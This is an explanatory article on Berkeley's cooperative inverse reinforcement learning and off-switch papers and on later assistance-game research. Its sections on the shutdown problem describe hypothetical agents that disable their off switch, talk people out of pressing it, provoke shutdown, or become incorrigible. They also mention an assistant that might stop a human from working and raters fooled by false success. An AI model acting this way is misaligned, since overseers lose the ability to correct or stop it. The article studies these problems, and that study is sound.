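# Four Berkeley papers that made deference and value learning into formal models (2016–2017)

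## The shutdown problem and the tools the papers used

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work but lets people switch it off. It is part of value alignment, the wider problem of making a machine pursue what people want when nobody can write that down completely. In 2016 and 2017, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote four conference papers that described both problems with small mathematical models. Each model has two players, a human (H) and a robot (R), which can be any artificial agent. R works for H's benefit but starts out unsure what H wants.

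*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, came first and presented the general game. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, then added an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, concerns a robot that receives many orders in a row. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, concerns a robot that treats the goal an engineer wrote down as a clue to the goal she had in mind.

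| Paper | Authors | First public version | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell | June 2016 | NIPS 2016 |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell | November 2016 | IJCAI 2017 |
| *Should Robots be Obedient?* | Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell | May 2017 | IJCAI 2017 |
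| *Inverse Reward Design* | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan | November 2017 | NIPS 2017 |

NIPS, now NeurIPS, is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and IJCAI is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Both cover AI in general and do not specialize in safety.

The papers' institutional home was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded at Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch grant on 29 August 2016, about two months after the first paper appeared. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, awarded $5,555,550 over five years. Abbeel and Dragan were among the investigators, along with Tom Griffiths at Berkeley and four researchers at Cornell and Michigan. Russell already had smaller sums from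 the Future of Life Institute, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety part of mainstream machine learning.

### Why a machine with a goal has a reason to stay on

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned the off switch as a way people might keep thinking machines subservient, but he did not sound reassured by it. Steve Omohundro gave the argument that the switch might fail its modern form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", including self-protection, unless their builders explicitly counteract them.

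Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Suppose it picks whichever actions it predicts will lead to the most chess. It can't play while it is off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off, and it will act to prevent that even if nobody programmed it to fear death. It also has a reason to protect its goal from editing, because it would play less chess if it stopped valuing chess.

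Russell gave a household example of the shutdown problem in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016). A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it is then more likely to succeed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in the off-switch paper.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, disagreed and held that machines will have no self-preservation instinct unless people build one in. Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that no such instinct is needed, because staying on is a subgoal of almost any objective people do build in. His reply applies only to a system that can foresee its own shutdown and act to prevent it, which a thermostat cannot. For systems that can,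 the argument is hard to fault, but it is verbal rather than mathematical and does not show how strong the incentive is or what would remove it.

### The attempt to repair the utility function

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) made the first serious attempt to state the problem, in *Corrigibility*. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford. They presented the paper at an AAAI conference workshop in Austin that January. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves these properties when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

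Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which scores outcomes and which may contain mistakes. They have a second one, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
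2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and by U_S if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how much utility a shutdown should give. Suppose normal operation gives 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can talk them out of it, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or provoke them, which raises it to 0.9. Either action reduces its utility by 1, but only if it keeps running. Its expected utilities are then as follows.

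| Shutdown pays | Leave the button alone | Talk them out of it | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent tries to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent misbehaves to get itself shut down. The agent leaves the programmers alone only when running and shutting down are worth the same to it, and a fixed reward cannot keep them equal for long. For example, if the agent wins a lottery, running becomes worth more than shutting down.

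Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment adjust itself, a technique that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had described earlier. When the button goes down, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Whatever the agent did first, its expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so it will not give up any U_N to change the chance of one. It still shuts down on command, because the correction is already fixed when it chooses its last action.

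This satisfies the first condition and, on one reading, the fifth, but Soares and colleagues show how it fails the rest. Before the button comes into play, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin is then heads in every case where the button isn't pressed, and the agent considers only those cases. It therefore values building the arm at 10 and builds it, causing its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails.

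The other failure concerns an agent's helpers, such as heavy machinery it writes control software for. The agent could make the machines halt when the button is pressed, but it won't if that takes any extra effort. However low U_S scores a runaway crane, the correction term offsets the loss. The authors thought a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might solve the coin problem. The crane problem looked worse to them because this offset is what makes the agent indifferent in the first place.

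In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sum up this work as showing that "at best" one can make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. If anything, that summary is generous, given the arm and the crane. In *The Off Switch*, slides for a talk, Hadfield-Menell traces the difficulty to the fixed reward. Suppose the robot's plan is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and the human presses the switch with probability 0.3 regardless of the plan's merit. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and disabling it is worth 10. If the plan is worth −10, leaving the switch alone is worth −7, so the robot does better to turn itself off. The value of leaving the switch alone is always a weighted average of the values of disabling it and shutting down, so it can never exceed both. A robot with one fixed reward function is therefore either dangerous,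 because it disables its switch, or useless, because it turns itself off, except when those two options have equal value.

The Berkeley group addressed this by making the press informative. If R is trying to serve H but isn't sure what she wants, and H presses because the plan is bad for her, then her press gives R information it needs.

Soares and colleagues had already considered making an agent uncertain about its utility function, and doubted that this would be enough. Their example is an agent that must learn what satisfies people and maximize their internal satisfaction. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them. If the learning rule is badly chosen, uncertainty within it does not let people correct the rule itself. The Berkeley theorems do not refute this objection, because they assume that the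 robot's learning rule is right.

### Decisions, hidden facts and beliefs

The four papers take their tools from ordinary AI research. A household robot that brings H a drink in the morning can illustrate all of these tools.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a decision-maker that acts step by step in a world it can see. It has a set of states (R is at the counter, the drink is on the desk, there is a puddle on the floor), a set of actions (carry, mop, wait), and the probabilities of what follows each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how R got there. A *reward function* assigns each step a number, say 3 for coffee on the desk and 0 for everything else. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards. If carrying the cup succeeds nine times in ten, the reward arrives one step later, and γ is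 0.9, then carrying is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation. For example, it might pick "carry" at the counter and "mop" after a spill. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t.

In a *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP), some of the state is hidden. R cannot observe whether the water in the kettle is hot. It sees only a light, which comes on 80 percent of the time when the water is hot and 20 percent of the time when it is cold. R therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possibility, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observation under that possibility, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If R starts at 30 percent for hot and the light comes on, the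 products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for hot and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for cold, so the posterior for hot is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent.

In the Berkeley papers, the hidden fact that matters is H's own reward function. The reward parameter, θ, determines what she wants. In the kitchen example, θ has two possible values, "coffee person" and "tea person".

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the method for finding θ by observing behaviour. It looks for the reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. For example, if R sees H make herself coffee, it concludes that she probably values coffee. More than one reward function usually explains the same behaviour. If H takes coffee over tea, R can't tell from that one choice whether she likes coffee slightly more or a great deal more.

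### A rule for human error

To learn from behaviour, R needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. Perfect rationality is a brittle one, because a single slip would then rule out the truth for good. The papers mostly use a *noisily rational* human instead, a model that earlier IRL researchers had already adopted. H picks an option with probability proportional to exp(value/β), where β is the noise level. At β = 0 she always takes the best option, and as β grows her choices approach a coin flip. (Some papers, including the one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, use an inverted scale on which large numbers mean accuracy.)

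Let coffee be worth 3 to H and tea 1. At a noise level of 1 she picks coffee with probability

e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72) ≈ 0.88

At a noise level of 4, the exponents fall to 0.75 and 0.25, and the probability is 2.12 / (2.12 + 1.28) ≈ 0.62. For a given noise level, the probability depends only on the gap between the two values. If the gap grows from 2 to 20, even the noisier H chooses correctly more than 99 times in 100, so she errs mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a very simple kind of suboptimality. It leaves out people who are consistently wrong about something important.

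The noise level also affects how much R learns from each choice. Suppose R thinks H is equally likely to be a coffee person, who values coffee at 3 and tea at 1, or a tea person, with the values reversed. If H picks coffee once, R's belief that she is a coffee person rises to 88 percent at a noise level of 1, but only to 62 percent at a noise level of 4. At the higher noise level, a second choice of coffee raises that belief to 73 percent.

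### When uncertainty makes no difference

Being unsure about the reward does not by itself change what a robot does. Suppose R assigns equal probability to the two kinds of H and can bring coffee, tea or water. Water is worth 2.2 to either kind. Coffee is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, for an average of 2, and tea also averages 2, so R brings water. A second robot with no uncertainty, whose engineer set the values at 2 for coffee, 2 for tea and 2.2 for water, would also bring water, and an observer could not tell the two robots apart by watching them.

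This holds for any MDP in which R cannot learn about θ. Under a given policy the expected total reward, averaged over θ, is

Σ_θ P(θ) · E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] = E[Σ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ)]

where R̄ is the average reward function, Σ_θ P(θ) R(s, a; θ). The two sides are equal because nothing R sees depends on θ, so its states and actions have the same probabilities whichever θ is true, and the average can move inside the sum. Every policy earns the same under the average reward function as under the full belief, and so the same policy comes out best. A robot of this kind has every reason Omohundro described to guard its switch, however modest its belief about what H wants.

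The equality no longer holds once R can watch H before it acts. R can then bring whichever drink she reaches for, coffee or tea. At a noise level of 1, this has an expected value of 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 ≈ 2.76, well above the 2.2 for water. At a noise level of 4, the value is about 2.24, hardly better than water. Beyond a noise level of roughly 4.9, her reach is too unreliable to act on, and R brings water whatever she does.

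All four papers depend on this fact or on an exception to it. In the off-switch game, H's decision to press is the observation that breaks the equality. In the obedience paper, R keeps learning from orders but acts on its current average after each one. *Inverse Reward Design* has its robot avoid risk, because a robot that maximized expected reward would ignore its doubts about the engineer's goal. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game, once the teaching is over and R works alone, its best policy is to treat the average θ as the true one.

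## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a game with one hidden, shared reward

With inverse reinforcement learning, a robot R that doesn't know whether H prefers coffee or tea could watch her in the kitchen, work out her reward function and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their 2016 paper by identifying two flaws in this plan.

If R adopts H's reward function as its own, the obvious flaw is that R will want coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that such a robot would also wash its own face in the morning. H would rather have a robot that makes her coffee while she washes her face. An easy fix is to give R the fixed goal of maximizing H's reward, so that R only has to learn what that reward contains.

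The harder flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes H does her task efficiently, as if she were alone. People who know that a robot is learning from them behave differently. Someone making a quick coffee for herself doesn't stop to show where the spare beans are, or explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The standard method also gives R no chance to ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or to try making a cup under her guidance. The flaw is even clearer with language, because, as Hadfield-Menell pointed out, a robot that applies plain inverse reinforcement learning to H's speech learns how she would like it to talk rather than what she is asking for.

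### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made H and R two players in one game. A *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game is a Markov decision process with a second player, in which the only hidden information is the reward, which H knows and R does not. It has eight elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both players see | Where the tins, cups and kettle are |
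| Aᴴ | H's actions | Reach for the coffee tin, reach for the tea tin, wait |
| Aᴿ | R's actions | Serve coffee, serve tea, serve water, wait |
| T | Probabilities of the next state, given the present state and both actions | A served drink nearly always arrives |
| Θ | Possible values of θ; only H sees the true one | Coffee person, tea person |
| r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, the same for both players | 3 for her favourite drink, 1 for the other, 2.2 for water |
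| P₀ | Probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know | Half and half |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.9 |

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀, and only H sees θ. At every step, both players look at the current state and each picks an action. The same reward then counts towards both players' scores, they see each other's actions, and the game moves to the next state. Only H sees the reward's value, since R could otherwise often infer θ directly from it.

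Suppose H is a coffee person who wants one drink. At the first step she reaches for the coffee tin while R waits, and the reward is 0. At a noise level of 1, her reach raises R's belief that she is a coffee person to 88 percent, as before. At the second step R serves coffee. Discounting reduces the expected value from 2.76 to 2.49, which is still more than the 2.2 for serving water at once. Watching first has the higher expected value as long as γ is above about 0.8.

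H teaches and R learns because doing so raises their shared reward. The reward function has no separate term for teaching or learning. An earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP, already had a helper that guessed a person's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player to give her a reason to teach.

The paper contrasts this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs a pay scheme for an employee who has his own desires. R has no such separate desires, so all misalignment in the game comes from what R doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if people could characterize the correct reward function, they could program it in. R has the right motive by assumption, and the theorems concern only its lack of information, so they don't help with building a machine that has this motive.

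Hadfield-Menell distinguishes "CIRL" from "assistance game", though people often use the terms interchangeably. On AXRP, he described an assistance game as any sequential decision problem in which a person and an AI system share the person's goal, but only the person knows it at the start. He called CIRL the "simplest base case", with one person, a reward that never changes and a world both players can see. He said the real situation has many people, changing rewards and a lot of partial information.

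He also acknowledged that θ is hard to treat as both fixed and known to H. If it stands for everything she would want on reflection, it may well stay fixed, but she can hardly know it from the start. She does know what she feels like today, but that will be different tomorrow. A later model he worked on, the assistive multi-armed bandit, drops the assumption that H knows θ and lets her find out what she likes by trying things.

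### Why one secret makes the game easier to solve

An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for H and a policy for R that together earn the highest expected reward. Finding such a pair is extremely hard for games in general. A team problem in which each player has private information is a decentralized POMDP. Solving one is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The general exact methods take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

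The difficulty comes from private histories. Suppose each player privately sees one of two signals at every step. After ten steps, a player may have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. With four possible actions, there are 4¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign an action to each sequence, a number with 617 digits. This counts the options for only one player at one step, and the best option depends on what the other player may have seen.

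In a CIRL game, both players see the state and each other's actions. The only private information is θ, which H learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this information structure to replace the two players with one fictitious coordinator, a technique from a 2013 control theory result by Nayyar and colleagues.

The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step it gives R an action, and it gives H a lookup table with one action for every value of θ. H takes the action listed for her own θ. In the kitchen, the coordinator could tell R to wait and give H the table "coffee person: reach for coffee; tea person: reach for tea". If she reaches for coffee, the coordinator knows she is a coffee person and tells R to serve coffee. If H never slips, the plan is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

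The coordinator is a single decision-maker that doesn't know θ, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. The paper's main theorem states that this POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and that for every policy pair in the game the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. Because the coordinator knows exactly what R knows, its belief about θ is also R's belief. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current state and R's belief, so R doesn't need to remember anything else about the past, including which actions H took.

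With 100 world states and 10 values of θ, the coordinator has 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. But if H and R have four actions each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lookup tables for H. Combined with R's four actions, that gives the coordinator 4,194,304 joint choices at every step, and an eleventh value of θ would quadruple that number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem has a much larger action space and may still be very hard. The reduction still lowers the complexity exponentially compared with the general case, and it allows any POMDP algorithm to be used.

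### Two players who have not agreed on a plan

The theorem describes what H and R could achieve if a hypothetical coordinator programmed both with one plan before H learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality".

In the kitchen example, the natural plan above is worth 2.7, but so is its reverse, in which a person who wants coffee reaches for the tea tin, a person who wants tea reaches for the coffee tin, and R serves the opposite of whatever she touches. The two plans are worth the same because reaching for either tin carries no penalty. If H follows the natural plan and R follows the reverse, she gets the wrong drink every time. That outcome is worth 0.9, well below the 2.2 for a glass of water from a robot that ignored her.

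Hadfield-Menell discussed this trade-off on AXRP. With an agreed code, H can tell R almost anything about what she wants, and could even type out her whole reward function. But if she and R differ about the code, there is no limit to how bad the result can be. Learning by imitation conveys less, but it rests only on the modest assumption that people mostly do things they like. He thought optimal pairs were most useful for finding limits. If R is still unsure about something important even under the best pair, better teaching won't fix that, and R needs more interaction with H before anyone deploys it.

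Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask whether the two players can find a good plan without a coordinator. In their version, the game repeats for T rounds, and the human observes a hidden state of the world while the assistant observes only what she does. They measure *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint plan would have earned in hindsight. When each player runs its own learning algorithm, they guarantee that the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best plan's total, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players share a string of random numbers, the shortfall grows no faster than T^(1/2).

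Ignoring constants, those rates come to 0.1 and 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. The algorithms are the first provably efficient ones for learning in repeated assistance games, and they remove the need for a central planner. But they specify how the human learns as well as how the assistant does, so it is less clear what they guarantee for people who learn in their own way.

### Making the coordinator's problem smaller

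The millions of lookup tables were the first obstacle that researchers overcame. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) noticed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the coordinator doesn't need to try them all, because H knows θ and can work out her own best action.

Their method evaluates one plan for R at a time. A plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a rule v that picks a follow-up plan for each thing H might do. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, so it already has the value α of every follow-up plan. Let s stand for a world state together with a value of θ. Each of H's actions is then worth

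Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

and since H picks the best one, the whole plan is worth

α_σ(s) = r(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Q(s, aᴴ, σ)

Under the plan "wait, then serve whatever she reaches for", reaching for coffee is worth 3 to a coffee person and reaching for tea is worth 1. She therefore reaches for coffee, and the plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. This matches the coordinator's answer without using lookup tables. The algorithm now chooses only among R's own actions, so in the example with ten values of θ it has 4 choices per step instead of 4,194,304. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal.

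The same change lets R allow for human error. The coordinator's solution is optimal only if H never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues can replace the maximum with an average over H's actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each. Any model of her choices that depends on these values will work, including the noisily rational one.

They tested the method on a cooking task. H wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and can't tell R which. At each step, each player prepares one ingredient or nothing, and they earn a reward of 1 if they end up with the right dish. The times below show how long it took to find R's optimal policy with two ingredients as the number of recipes grew.

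| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the new method finished in five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours. Approximate versions of the algorithm handled a kitchen problem with about 10¹⁰ states.

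Malik and colleagues could now study good play in a fairly large game. If H cooks as though she were alone, bread is a sensible first move for either dish. In their model of her choices, she makes bread half the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup, so seeing her make it raises the probability R assigns to the sandwich from 50 percent to only 60 percent. In the optimal pair, H makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, and R infers from the pause that she wants a sandwich. With this signalling, the pair always made the right dish, while the pair based on inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

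That success depends partly on whether H signals to the robot in this way. When the simulated human did, the pair succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even if she also made random errors. When she cooked as though alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40 percent if she was not. A pilot study found some encouraging signs that real people do signal to a robot, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

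Even with these savings, a robot can't plan over all its possible future beliefs while it is working. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, avoid this problem for a class of games in which one action by H can reveal what she wants. R first models a human who ignores it and a robot that takes her actions at face value. It then computes how a human would act if she expected that robot, and uses this to interpret H's actual move. They prove that, for these games, one round of this reasoning reaches an optimal policy pair.

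Their example is a human and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. After the first two blocks, the shape H wants can continue only with a block at the side. The other shape can continue at the side or on top. If R starts with a 25 percent belief in the right shape and H puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

R still thinks the other shape is more likely and keeps building it. H can do nothing to stop it, even if she is perfectly rational and R knows that. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term. A robot that reasons one round further infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. So R can fail to accept correction because of how it interprets H's behaviour, even when it wants only what she wants.

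### Learning first or learning along the way

Most practical systems learn a reward function from human feedback and then optimize it, instead of solving the game. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) shows that this approach is a restricted kind of assistance game, in which H and R communicate in one phase and R acts in the next. In an unrestricted assistance game, R uses one policy for both, so it can consider how its actions will affect what it learns.

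One of their examples is a robot that has to bake a pie while H is busy elsewhere and can't say which filling she likes. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can only guess, but one that expects to learn more later makes the pastry, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she is free. It also asks fewer pointless questions, because it has no reason to find out where she wants wormy apples thrown away until it finds one.

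Shah and colleagues also reformulate the problem to make it easier to compute. They fix a model of how H behaves and look for R's best response to it, rather than searching for a pair of policies. Finding that response is again a single-agent POMDP. This avoids the question of how H and R come to agree on a plan, but R is only as good as its model of H. The POMDP is also hard to solve if H might want any of a very large number of things.

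### A building assistant in Minecraft

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of the video game Minecraft, H wants to build a particular house, and the assistant doesn't know which. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. θ is the complete plan of the house. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward, and doing so wrongly subtracts 1. As with the pie, the assistant can do some of the work while knowing little about θ. It can dig out the foundations as soon as H has marked their outline, but it can't add the decorations until it knows much more.

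Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model of H to imitate human players, then held it fixed. They first tried to find the best response to it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but this failed. An assistant that doesn't yet know the house places most blocks wrongly, and H's actions also affect the shared reward, so the assistant can hardly tell which of its moves helped. Early in training, it mostly learns that placing blocks loses points, and it ends up building almost nothing.

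They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. But they warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may have an incentive to stop the human from working. The shared reward is therefore an important part of the 2016 definition, but an engineer might easily give it up to make training work.

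Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, and this search requires the rules and the score. In an assistance game, both H's next move and the reward depend on the hidden θ, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict, from the episode so far, which block belongs at each position and what H will do next. It then plans with those predictions. The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that were not in the training data.

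| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human model | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The choice of human model also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight models with their actions. Two of the models treated H as a near-optimal planner, and one of these was close to the noisily rational human of the Berkeley papers. Both predicted real actions badly and built far too fast; the noisily rational one finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with these two models also did worst when paired with the other models. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recorded people with some planning. These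 results count against using noisy rationality as a working model of people, at least in long tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built the way companies build language models. One learned to predict a human builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. The other received further training to imitate a skilled human helper. A better human model needed 245 actions when it built alone. It needed 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

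In a study with sixteen people, each participant did a practice round and then built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human helper's at 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others.

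This is good evidence that a computer can solve a large assistance game well enough to help real people, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual way of training assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers become its reward, because they found no good way to rate single moves in Minecraft. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only a handful of recorded sessions. The players also saw their house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew θ exactly, which people rarely do when they ask for help.

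### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a proposal for chatbots. The actions would be the user's and assistant's messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would know θ, the assistant would gain nothing by convincing the user that it had succeeded when it hadn't. RLHF lacks this protection, since a rater who is fooled gives a high score.

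In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) developed a game of this kind and an assistant that plays it. In their *conversational assistance game*, the state includes the conversation so far, θ is the user's intent in plain language, and the reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for the messages the user has to read and write. They fix a model of the user, as Shah and colleagues did, which again reduces the game to a POMDP. But the algorithms of Malik and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues can't be used here, because nobody can list every possible intent or sentence.

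Their method, REVOIR, approximates the solution with an existing language model and needs no further training. The model generates a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the scores and estimates how much better it could act. It asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. In the kitchen, a question that gets a clear answer leads to a drink worth 3, while serving water without asking is worth 2.2. Such a question is therefore worthwhile if the penalty to H is less than 0.8.

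The calculation changes when the user can correct a mistake. If R serves coffee without asking, H has to correct it only half the time, when she wanted tea. Acting first is then better unless a correction is more than twice as burdensome as a question. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that only REVOIR adapted in this way. It needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it, while every other method needed more. Reasoning models without such a calculation also tended to ask for less clarification when they reasoned for longer, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to their first interpretation.

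In a simulated household where the assistant cooks for a user with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

Language models simulated the users in both tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name trials with real people as an important next step. In their check of the simulated user for the factual questions, it agreed with human judges on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that becomes useful only after a second one. In the 2016 game, R knows exactly how much reward each outcome brings for each value of θ. REVOIR relies on a language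 model to estimate that reward, so it can understand a request perfectly and still be wrong about what would satisfy the user.

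## Why a good teacher does not simply demonstrate

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, H has a reason to teach R, because R's choices affect the reward they share. To work out how she should teach, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a two-phase version of the game, which they call an apprenticeship game. H and R take turns in the learning phase, and in the examples below H acts while R watches. R works alone in the deployment phase. Engineers often train robots this way, by having a person demonstrate a task that the robot then does alone.

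In the deployment phase, R gets no further evidence about θ, so the best it can do is maximize reward for its average estimate of θ. That estimate depends on how R interprets what it saw H do. Most methods assume *expert demonstration*, in which H maximizes her immediate reward as if no robot were learning from her. If she does, R's best response is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to her actions and then act on its average estimate. The remaining question is whether H should still behave like an expert when R responds this way.

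### Paperclips and staples

Suppose H needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. R initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. H goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. R then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

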